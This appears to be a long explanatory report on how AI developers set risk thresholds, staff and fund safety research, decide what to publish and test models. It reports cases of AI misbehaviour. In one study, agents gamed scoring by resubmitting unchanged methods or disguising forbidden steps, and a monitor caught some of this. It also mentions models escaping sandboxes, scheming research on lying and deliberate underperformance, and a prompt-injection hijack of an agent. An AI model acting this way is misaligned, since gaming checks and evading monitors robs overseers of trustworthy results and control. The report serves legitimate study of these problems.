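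Google DeepMind took the opposite approach five months later. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative said that Google DeepMind had developed new evaluations for this, some with human participants.

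Google agrees that manipulation does its harm slowly and that society can defend itself. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats these as reasons not to demand very expensive security for models capable of it, but still covers manipulation. Since both companies were looking at much the same danger, they probably disagree about what a framework is for.

In May 2026, OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk in its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The framework covers cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Under manipulation, OpenAI includes election interference and other campaigns to distort public opinion.

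Legal duties led OpenAI to include manipulation in a framework, but the company calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no risk tiers or threshold for it. It has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN threats and loss of control. OpenAI thinks monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, which a company can often spot only once accounts start to act together.

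### How a threshold is written

A usable threshold has to describe who gets the model's help, what they could do without it, and what they can do with it. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical threats if it gives "meaningful" help that enables a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background to create a known threat of either kind. That help is measured against what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

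To set a threshold, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities the model would need. Suppose an attack on a water company requires finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, getting in unnoticed and damaging the pumps. If the attackers can already do the last two, the model needs only the first two. Google calls the resulting threshold a Critical Capability Level. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant but not severe". *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) counts five critical levels and two tracked ones.

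The developers' thresholds for weapons look alike at first, but they differ in the details.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody at all | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a biological one from start to finish without human help |
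| Anthropic, May 2025 | Someone with a basic scientific or technical education | Making and deploying a CBRN weapon |
| Google, critical level | People or groups with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google, tracked level | People or groups with low to medium resources | A material risk of CBRN attacks that do significant but not severe harm |

OpenAI's second and third governance tiers for CBRN threats repeat its High and Critical levels almost word for word, and so do its cyber tiers. The first CBRN tier covers models that give little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts.

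OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's threshold depend on a person's training, while Google's depends on resources. OpenAI's threshold would therefore cover a rich amateur, but Google's might not, and the reverse is true of a biologist with no money. Google also uses expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its size. For example, if a model raised the yearly chance of an attack killing 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, it would add 20 expected deaths a year. Google never puts a number on "severe", so an outsider can't tell whether that would be expected harm at severe scale.

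*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member of the research organisation GovAI, makes a similar complaint. The main difference between Google's two CBRN levels is "significant" versus "severe", but the reviewer finds that Google does not explain what separates these terms in practice. The reviewer welcomes the tracked levels because they start the work earlier, but wants Google to justify its choice of levels better. OpenAI does better on both points, since it has published its criteria and a figure for severe harm. But OpenAI's phrase "meaningful" help is as open to interpretation as Anthropic's "significantly".

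The differences matter more in cybersecurity, because they affect what a company has to do. OpenAI rates a model High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google has a single cyber level, for models that help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. Google could therefore place a model that OpenAI would have to stop developing at the same level as a much weaker one. Google would still need a safety case before a general release, but it recommends only moderately strong security for the weights. It argues that, given automated defence and society's ability to adapt, the benefits of stricter security wouldn't justify the harm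 to innovation.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, describes the new structure as more sensible but raises concerns about the thresholds, especially those for cyber. If OpenAI set the High cyber level too high, it would lose protection against misalignment as well as hackers, because cyber is the only tracked area where reaching High also obliges OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

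OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a measurable rate. One sign of Critical is that AI produces a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. Anyone with the dates could check this, but OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator, because the company would already have been past the threshold for months when the sign was confirmed. OpenAI therefore also has a leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which gives earlier warning but is much harder to verify. Google's threshold for accelerated AI research also lags, since a model reaches it only once it "has been used" to speed up progress substantially. Google tries to compensate with alert thresholds set slightly below each critical level.

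Even when a developer sets a threshold years ahead, a model can also reach it before the rules that go with it are ready. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework when it announced in August 2026 that Astra might have reached that level.

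### Harm that never makes a single incident

OpenAI sets a much lower bar for severity in its governance framework than in its older Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework sets the bar at death or grave injury to "thousands" of people, or "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage. The governance framework includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the newer threshold is 40 times lower for people and 200 times lower for money. The comparison is rough because the newer threshold doesn't count grave injuries.

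The words "single incident" exclude a lot of harm, including harm spread across many users. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of them each year, perhaps by worsening a mental illness.

100,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 1,000 people a year

If every case were a death, the total would be 20 times the governance framework's threshold, but no single incident would come close to meeting it. Each death would happen in a different home and have a different history, and probably nobody would connect them.

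Tests before release would be unlikely to find the problem either. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, a developer would have to follow about 300,000 users for a year. Seeing a case would not show that the chatbot caused it. If 10 in 100,000 people suffered the same harm every year without the chatbot, the developer would have to notice a rise from 10,000 cases to 11,000 among its users.

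OpenAI's definition of severe harm "includes" risks above its threshold, so the company could choose to treat a slower harm as severe too. The Preparedness Framework doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. If a chatbot with a billion users harmed 1 in 100,000 of them each year, that would be 10,000 people, enough to meet the threshold of "thousands". The harm might still fail the framework's other criteria because it is neither net new nor instantaneous. A company could also argue that the harm is remediable because a product change would prevent later cases, though that change wouldn't undo the harm to people already affected.

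Some of the other societal concerns don't produce deaths or property damage. If AI concentrates power, the loss is political and may not show up in death tolls or damage estimates until long afterwards.

### The case for a short list

OpenAI defends its high bar in a footnote, saying that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. In its first framework, the 2023 *Preparedness Framework*, the company similarly planned to study a few categories of risk in depth while looking out for dangers that nobody had thought of.

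Developers have a good practical reason to limit how many categories they track. Each one needs a threat model, tests that staff can repeat for each major release, and safeguards that someone has to build and try to break. A company with 30 categories would probably handle most of them badly. It would also get more false alarms, and managers who have delayed several releases over false alarms are likely to look for ways to avoid the next delay.

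The criterion that excludes most societal concerns reflects a real difference in whether a company can correct a harm after release. Iterative deployment can work for a chatbot that encourages emotional reliance, because the company can change the chatbot next month, but not for a pathogen that is already spreading. It makes sense to reserve the power to stop a release for harms that can't be corrected afterward, and to handle slower ones by changing the product.

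This defence assumes that the company looks for the slower harms, which often only the company can do. In the invented example, only the developer has the records of 300,000 users. To check whether a concern has moved or disappeared, an outsider can look for another document that specifies who is responsible for the concern, how it is measured and at what point the company must act.

A developer that keeps a short list of emergencies can still set lighter duties for lesser harms. In September 2025, Google narrowed its critical levels to the threats that need the strictest treatment, as Flynn and colleagues explained. Seven months later, it added the tracked levels below some of those critical levels. A developer could do something similar for slow harms by setting a yearly rate of serious cases per 100,000 users above which it must change the product.

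## Turning a concern into research and deciding what to publish

To research a concern, a company first has to turn it into a question that an experiment can answer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) began with the worry that alignment research might not keep up with AI development, because AI models were already helping to build their successors. Researchers can't settle that with an experiment, but they can give AI agents a specific piece of alignment work and measure how well the agents do it. If the agents do it well, AI could speed up alignment research too.

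The company then needs people and computing time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that people were their bottleneck, because they had far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. A good result has no effect until someone builds it into how the company trains or tests its models.

### The automated researchers study

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of a model. Working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, they chose ten failures that public benchmarks (standard tests with fixed scoring) already measure, so nobody had to judge by eye whether a fix worked. An agent's mistakes could go unnoticed on questions that people find hard to judge.

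| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something under pressure that it has the information to know is false |
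| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write it up as a short paper and submit its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small open model (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters) for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it on a forum where the other four could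 build on it.

The agents could not use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly damaged the small model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

They scored a method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score it closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

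A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75 per cent of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed, which is lower when results are uneven. If a method closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57 per cent but the geometric mean is 40. If it makes no progress on one of them, its overall score is zero.

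The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap on each, according to Anthropic. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Those methods also helped in almost every case when tested with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so a company using this approach needs several good tests for each failure.

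### Twenty-eight human researchers

For comparison, 28 researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues carried out and scored the researchers' 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

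The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't claim it was even. The people submitted an idea and never saw a score, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The winning method was the best of about 150, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. Five agents also worked in parallel, so their 6.4 hours amounted to about 32 hours of work. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. The geometric mean may partly explain this, since a researcher whose idea fixed four of the five benchmarks would have scored zero, with no chance to find out why.

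Anthropic's summary makes the agents' lead over the human researchers look larger than it was. It reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the humans 20 per cent, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. According to the same summary, the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed well over half the gap.

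Cost is the stronger argument for the agents. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150, so five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours, and one researcher cost $1,200 for eight. For roughly the price of one human proposal, a company gets about 150 tested methods, though it also has to pay for the graphics processors.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This does not show that the agents no longer need people, because both sets had read the same published research and mostly refined what they found there. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique.

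### From a result to a training run

Chen and colleagues next tried this on a model that a company might sell. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap on Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

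That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri score itself, whereas Petri had been an independent check in the experiments on small models. The 65 per cent also covers only the ten chosen failures. Nobody tested whether the gains last through heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which matters a great deal if Pachocki is right that hard goals can teach a model to twist good principles.

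The agents sometimes cheated. An AI monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In others, an agent imitated a benchmark or disguised a step that the rules forbade. None of the 39 became a method that Chen and colleagues reported. The monitor may have missed some cases, and it was the same model as the agents. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that later models may not.

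An agent also can't work on a failure so new or rare that no benchmark exists, because it has no target to optimize. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, so each attempt would take far longer than half an hour. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability.

Anthropic has released the code and says it plans further work on production models. The path from research into training is a little clearer at OpenAI, which describes testing improvements at scale, watching for misaligned behaviour as it does so, and then adding the successful ideas to a core training run. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, for example by rewarding models for honesty about their own actions. Research can also change the tests. During training and again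 before deployment, OpenAI now measures how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

### The Superalignment promise

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The team planned to start by building an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

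The words "to date" limit OpenAI's promise to a fifth of the computing capacity it had in 2023, which is much less than a fifth of all its computing over the four years. Suppose the company could do 100 units of computing a year in 2023 and doubled its capacity every year. Over four years it would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. A fifth of the 2023 capacity, kept up for four years, is 80 units, or about 5 per cent of the total. If the promise meant a fifth of one year's capacity spread over the four years, it was 20 units, or just over 1 per cent.

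Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received even that. They said it got far less, through an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and one said the promise never had clear metrics. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* reported. By August, about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there, according to Kokotajlo's count in Fortune (2024).

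Leike went to Anthropic, where he co-authored the study by Wen and colleagues, in which agents look for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. The research plan therefore continued at a competitor after the team and its budget were gone.

### A separate team or a shared one

A separate safety team can spend years on a problem that no current product has. Its leader can also object to a launch without being responsible for the launch date. But the team may have so little contact with the people who train the models that they can ignore its results. Researchers inside the training teams see problems sooner and can fix them directly, though their manager may also have a product to finish.

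OpenAI has moved towards the integrated model. It argues that responsible development needs a lot of safety work "tightly integrated" with the rest. It also helps fund independent research through The Alignment Project. In July 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

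Teams with broader tasks have not lasted long either. Business Insider reported that OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The month before, OpenAI had created a mission alignment team to promote the company's stated mission. It moved that team's seven members elsewhere in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

In August 2026 it was unclear whether OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, still existed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and divided its work among others. OpenAI denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Wired called the reorganisation of OpenAI's alignment teams messy, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The reorganisation came while OpenAI was dealing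 with models that had escaped their sandboxes.

None of this proves that OpenAI does less safety research than before, and integrated researchers may well get more done. But outsiders notice when a company closes a named team, and they may have no way to tell when it gives integrated researchers other work. A company that integrates its safety research could make up for this by publishing how many people spend most of their time on it.

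Outsiders know the most about how OpenAI organizes its safety research, largely because people there have talked to reporters. Anthropic relies partly on its Fellows Program, which produced *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an agent that corrects safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias. Google DeepMind had a dedicated AGI safety and alignment team by 2024. Microsoft, Meta and xAI have disclosed much less about who does this work and how much they spend on it.

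### A fixed share or a request each time

With a fixed share of computing, safety researchers can plan a long experiment without competing with a product launch every few months. But a company can meet the target by stretching the definition of safety research, because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product. The company may also not know how to use the computing well. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, said after resigning that alignment lacks the necessary science rather than resources ("we don't know how", as quoted by thezvi).

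Allocating computing by request lets a company put it where it is most useful at the time. The automated researchers study needed only half an hour on one processor for each method, so a fixed fifth of a company's computing would have been far more than it needed. A study of agents that work for days could need much more than that study did. The danger is that safety research gets too little computing whenever something else is urgent, as seems to have happened to Superalignment.

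In 2026, by contrast, urgency led OpenAI to put more resources into safety. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said in an interview quoted by thezvi that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. OpenAI also gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved its research into more secure computing environments. These decisions were sensible, but the company made them after an incident, and Altman did not say how much compute it had shifted.

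OpenAI did publish one figure, which is easy to confuse with the 2023 promise. Its monitoring uses computing equal to about 20 per cent of the inference computing (the computing used to run a model) that it monitors. This covers monitoring the most capable models while OpenAI trains, tests and uses them, rather than research into new alignment methods. OpenAI has not said what share of its total computing it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out. If the share were a quarter, monitoring would take about 5 per cent of the total.

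In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security and related tasks. A share of staff is easier to check than a share of computing because people have job titles, though "related" could be read broadly. A developer that wanted outsiders to trust a computing budget for safety research would have to publish its total computing, the amount that went to safety research and what it counted as safety research.

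### Who reads a paper first

Even the automated researchers depended on what other people had published. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed about 21 per cent of the gap instead of 29. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the figures are only suggestive. But if companies publish less of their safety research, other researchers and their agents have less to build on.

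Several kinds of reviewer may have to approve a draft. A security specialist will ask whether it helps an attacker, a lawyer whether it gives away trade secrets, and someone in public relations how it makes the company look. Any of them can delay a paper, and they may all call it "sensitive" even though their concerns differ.

GPT‑2 is the best-known case of a developer delaying a release because of danger. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released bigger versions in May and August and the largest in November, when it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse. Altman now considers the worry misplaced, but outsiders could assess the decision because OpenAI had said what it was withholding and why, and had published the main results. Two graduate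 students trained their own version that August, which gave others a chance to test whether the fear was justified before OpenAI's last release.

Google's review of "sensitive topics" had a different aim. Reuters reported in December 2020 that researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they worked on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to show its technology in a negative light. A manager reviewing a paper on recommendation systems told the researchers to "strike a positive tone". A draft had mentioned YouTube, but the researchers later removed their references to Google's products. Readers of the final paper could not have known about the change, and Reuters learned of it only because it had seen the draft and internal correspondence.

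Commercial reasons seem to have played a large part in deciding what Google DeepMind published. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Current and former staff also described reluctance to publish findings that made Google's Gemini look less capable or less safe than its rivals. A six-month delay is a reasonable way to protect a better training method, but delaying evidence that a product is unsafe leaves users exposed to the risk in the meantime.

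In 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects, such as job losses. The economist Tom Cunningham left, complaining of a tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, and OpenAI denied suppressing findings. Kwon's point is fair, but building a good solution to job losses requires knowing how large they are. Anthropic, which has similar commercial interests, publishes an Economic Index with data on how people use Claude at work.

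OpenAI had shown earlier signs of trouble over publishing. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, left in 2024 partly for more freedom to publish. Before that, Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company (Fortune, 2024).

### Dangerous detail and unwelcome findings

A company can usually remove a dangerous detail and still publish the conclusion. If a model helps beginners with one stage of making a pathogen, the company can report how much it helped without naming the stage. It can also say that it has left something out, and show the full version to a government body or another laboratory. But if the company withholds a finding because it is unwelcome, readers lose the conclusion itself. One way to tell whether a reviewer's objection is about safety is to ask whether the reviewer would still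 object if the result made the company look good.

OpenAI accepted much the same distinction in November 2026, when it let four outside organisations examine its models from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for publication, disclosure periods and disputes. Under the terms for Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo may tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls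 the right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal.

OpenAI could still use confidentiality as a pretext to withhold an embarrassing finding, since the evidence behind it will often be confidential. But readers would at least know that something was missing. The company's own researchers do not have the same published guarantee.

Outsiders can look for weaker signs, such as a question that a company used to study and no longer mentions, or a comparison with rivals that covers speed and cost but leaves out safety. They can also compare versions of the same work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), the blog version of the automated researchers study, claimed that the agents' methods preserved general capability. The paper says they "largely" preserved it, and its title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". The paper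 is the more careful version, and a change like that isn't evidence of suppression. Informal outlets, such as OpenAI's alignment research blog for "informal updates", make it easier to publish a small or awkward result that would never become a full paper.

The automated researchers followed a stricter rule. Each agent had to write up its method before it saw any results, and the system froze the text so that the agent could not change it to fit them. A company could do the same for its human researchers by filing a short description of each safety study with an outside body before the work begins. The company could keep the description secret while the details were dangerous, but the outside body would know that the study existed and could ask what had happened to it.

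## Testing a model and letting outside assessors in

Once researchers have worked out how a harm could happen, the company must find out whether a particular model could cause it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers start by testing whether a model has an ability that could lead to severe harm. If it does, they add safeguards, test those too, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model that refuses every question about viruses may still be able to answer them, so staff test its abilities with the refusals removed, then test its safeguards with the refusals in place.

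### From a threat to a test

Staff begin with a specific scenario from their threat model. For pathogens, the scenario might involve a beginner who could buy equipment and find published research, but would get stuck when an experiment failed for no obvious reason. Staff would then test the model's ability to troubleshoot experiments.

Staff can't test the harm itself, so they measure a proxy that should rise and fall with the danger. For example, they might write 200 questions about failed but harmless laboratory procedures and ask working virologists for the answers. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, so a bad result is harder to explain away.

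The staff then try to draw out everything the model can do, which developers call elicitation. They give it tools, better prompts and repeated attempts. They also test a version that doesn't refuse requests, because someone who stole the weights could easily make one. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's safety training.

OpenAI treats the result of one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, since other people may later find better methods. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes, for example, how researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The researchers at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws. After more work, they combined them with a trick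 that hijacks the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time.

Staff run automated tests first because these are easy enough to repeat on every version of a model. If the model does badly even after serious efforts to draw out its best performance, they can usually stop there, because a model that can't explain why an experiment failed won't be much help to a beginner who is stuck. If it does well, they bring in experts and perhaps run a laboratory trial with real beginners.

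OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. The score shows that the model can answer questions a virologist wrote, but a beginner would still have to ask the right question, notice a wrong answer and do the work by hand. Tests that are easy to run are therefore most useful while models fail them. Once models pass, the company can no longer use these tests to rule the danger out, and it still doesn't know whether the danger is real.

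### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 60 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model with its safeguards on, and all 60 fail. The true success rate could still be well above zero. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

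(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 60 clean runs the bound is 3/60, or 5 per cent, so the testers can't rule out that the model gives in once in every 20 attempts. They need about 300 clean runs for a bound of 1 per cent and about 3,000 for 0.1 per cent. The figure of 300,000 users in the earlier example, where a chatbot harms 1 person in 100,000, comes from the same rule.

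Even a 1 per cent success rate for attacks isn't very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, which is one reason companies also monitor and close accounts.

The bound holds only if the attempts are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one request may all fail for the same reason, in which case they show little more than a single attempt would. The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried, so a new jailbreak can work every time on a model that resisted 3,000 attempts with the old ones.

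### Precaution in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model whose biological danger they could neither establish nor rule out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with the stronger safeguards its policy required for models past its weapons threshold, though it had not determined that the model had crossed that threshold. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI has since written this practice into its governance framework as an example of a safety margin.

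The decisions look sensible because releasing a dangerous model without safeguards could have killed people, which is far worse than wasting money on safeguards for a harmless model and blocking some legitimate questions from biologists.

However, a company that has already added the safeguards has less reason to pay for a trial that would show whether it needed them. It can keep giving new models the same rating without anyone learning how much the models help. The precaution also works less well at the next threshold up, where the safeguards cost more and a company has a stronger reason to say that its model is below the threshold.

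Anthropic's September 2026 system card has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. A company can get some direct evidence about CB-1 by giving beginners a harmless version of the task. No responsible company would test CB-2 by asking a skilled team to invent a new pathogen, so developers have to rely on harmless research problems and experts' opinions of the model's ideas. This gives readers more reason to want an outside opinion. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

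### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that measured uplift much more directly than a written test can. They had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks that resembled the work of making a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent finished the whole series, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

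Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. The trial found no sign that the models helped beginners finish, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect. A trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

Individual tasks gave more data because many more people succeeded at them. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have helped or hurt, though the estimate leans towards some help. Modest gains on each task could add up. If a project has three tasks in a row and a model multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4, it multiplies the chance of finishing by about 2.7. The completion figures show no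 such gain, however.

The trial is useful evidence about the two precautionary decisions because its models came from the same period. Companies could no longer rule out the danger with their tests, yet beginners who used such models didn't finish more often, which is a good reason not to read a high test score as proof of uplift. This result doesn't make the decisions wrong, because the interval includes worrying effects and the results came more than half a year after the releases.

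The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. A newer model may give better advice, notice a beginner's mistake sooner or plan the whole project, and none of the 153 people had that help. Better advice might change the results a lot if most beginners failed because they misunderstood what had gone wrong, but not much if they lacked hands-on practice. The 6.6 per cent figure for beginners without AI should stay useful for longer, as a rough baseline for a trial with newer models. Such a trial would need several hundred people, and the company would need to start it well before deciding on release.

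### Too little time

Elicitation takes time, and testers who run out of time tend to underestimate what the model can do. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT‑4o for catastrophic risk into about a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Outside testers had similar trouble the next year. TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4‑mini before their release. METR expected that more effort to elicit the models' capabilities would have produced higher scores. It also concluded that testing before deployment "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

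In September 2026, METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days. It used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research. METR called the evaluation preliminary and didn't try to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. In ten days, assessors can run many copies of a model in parallel, but people still have to read what the copies did, repair broken tests and think of better prompts.

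Developers can reduce deadline pressure by testing during training, before launch is close. They can also keep testing after release, as the government researchers did with ChatGPT agent, though that could be too late if a model can help someone make a pathogen.

### Models that recognise a test

A test result is only useful if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research studied scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. They measured covert actions, such as lying, withholding relevant information or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then trained two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per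 cent for o4‑mini.

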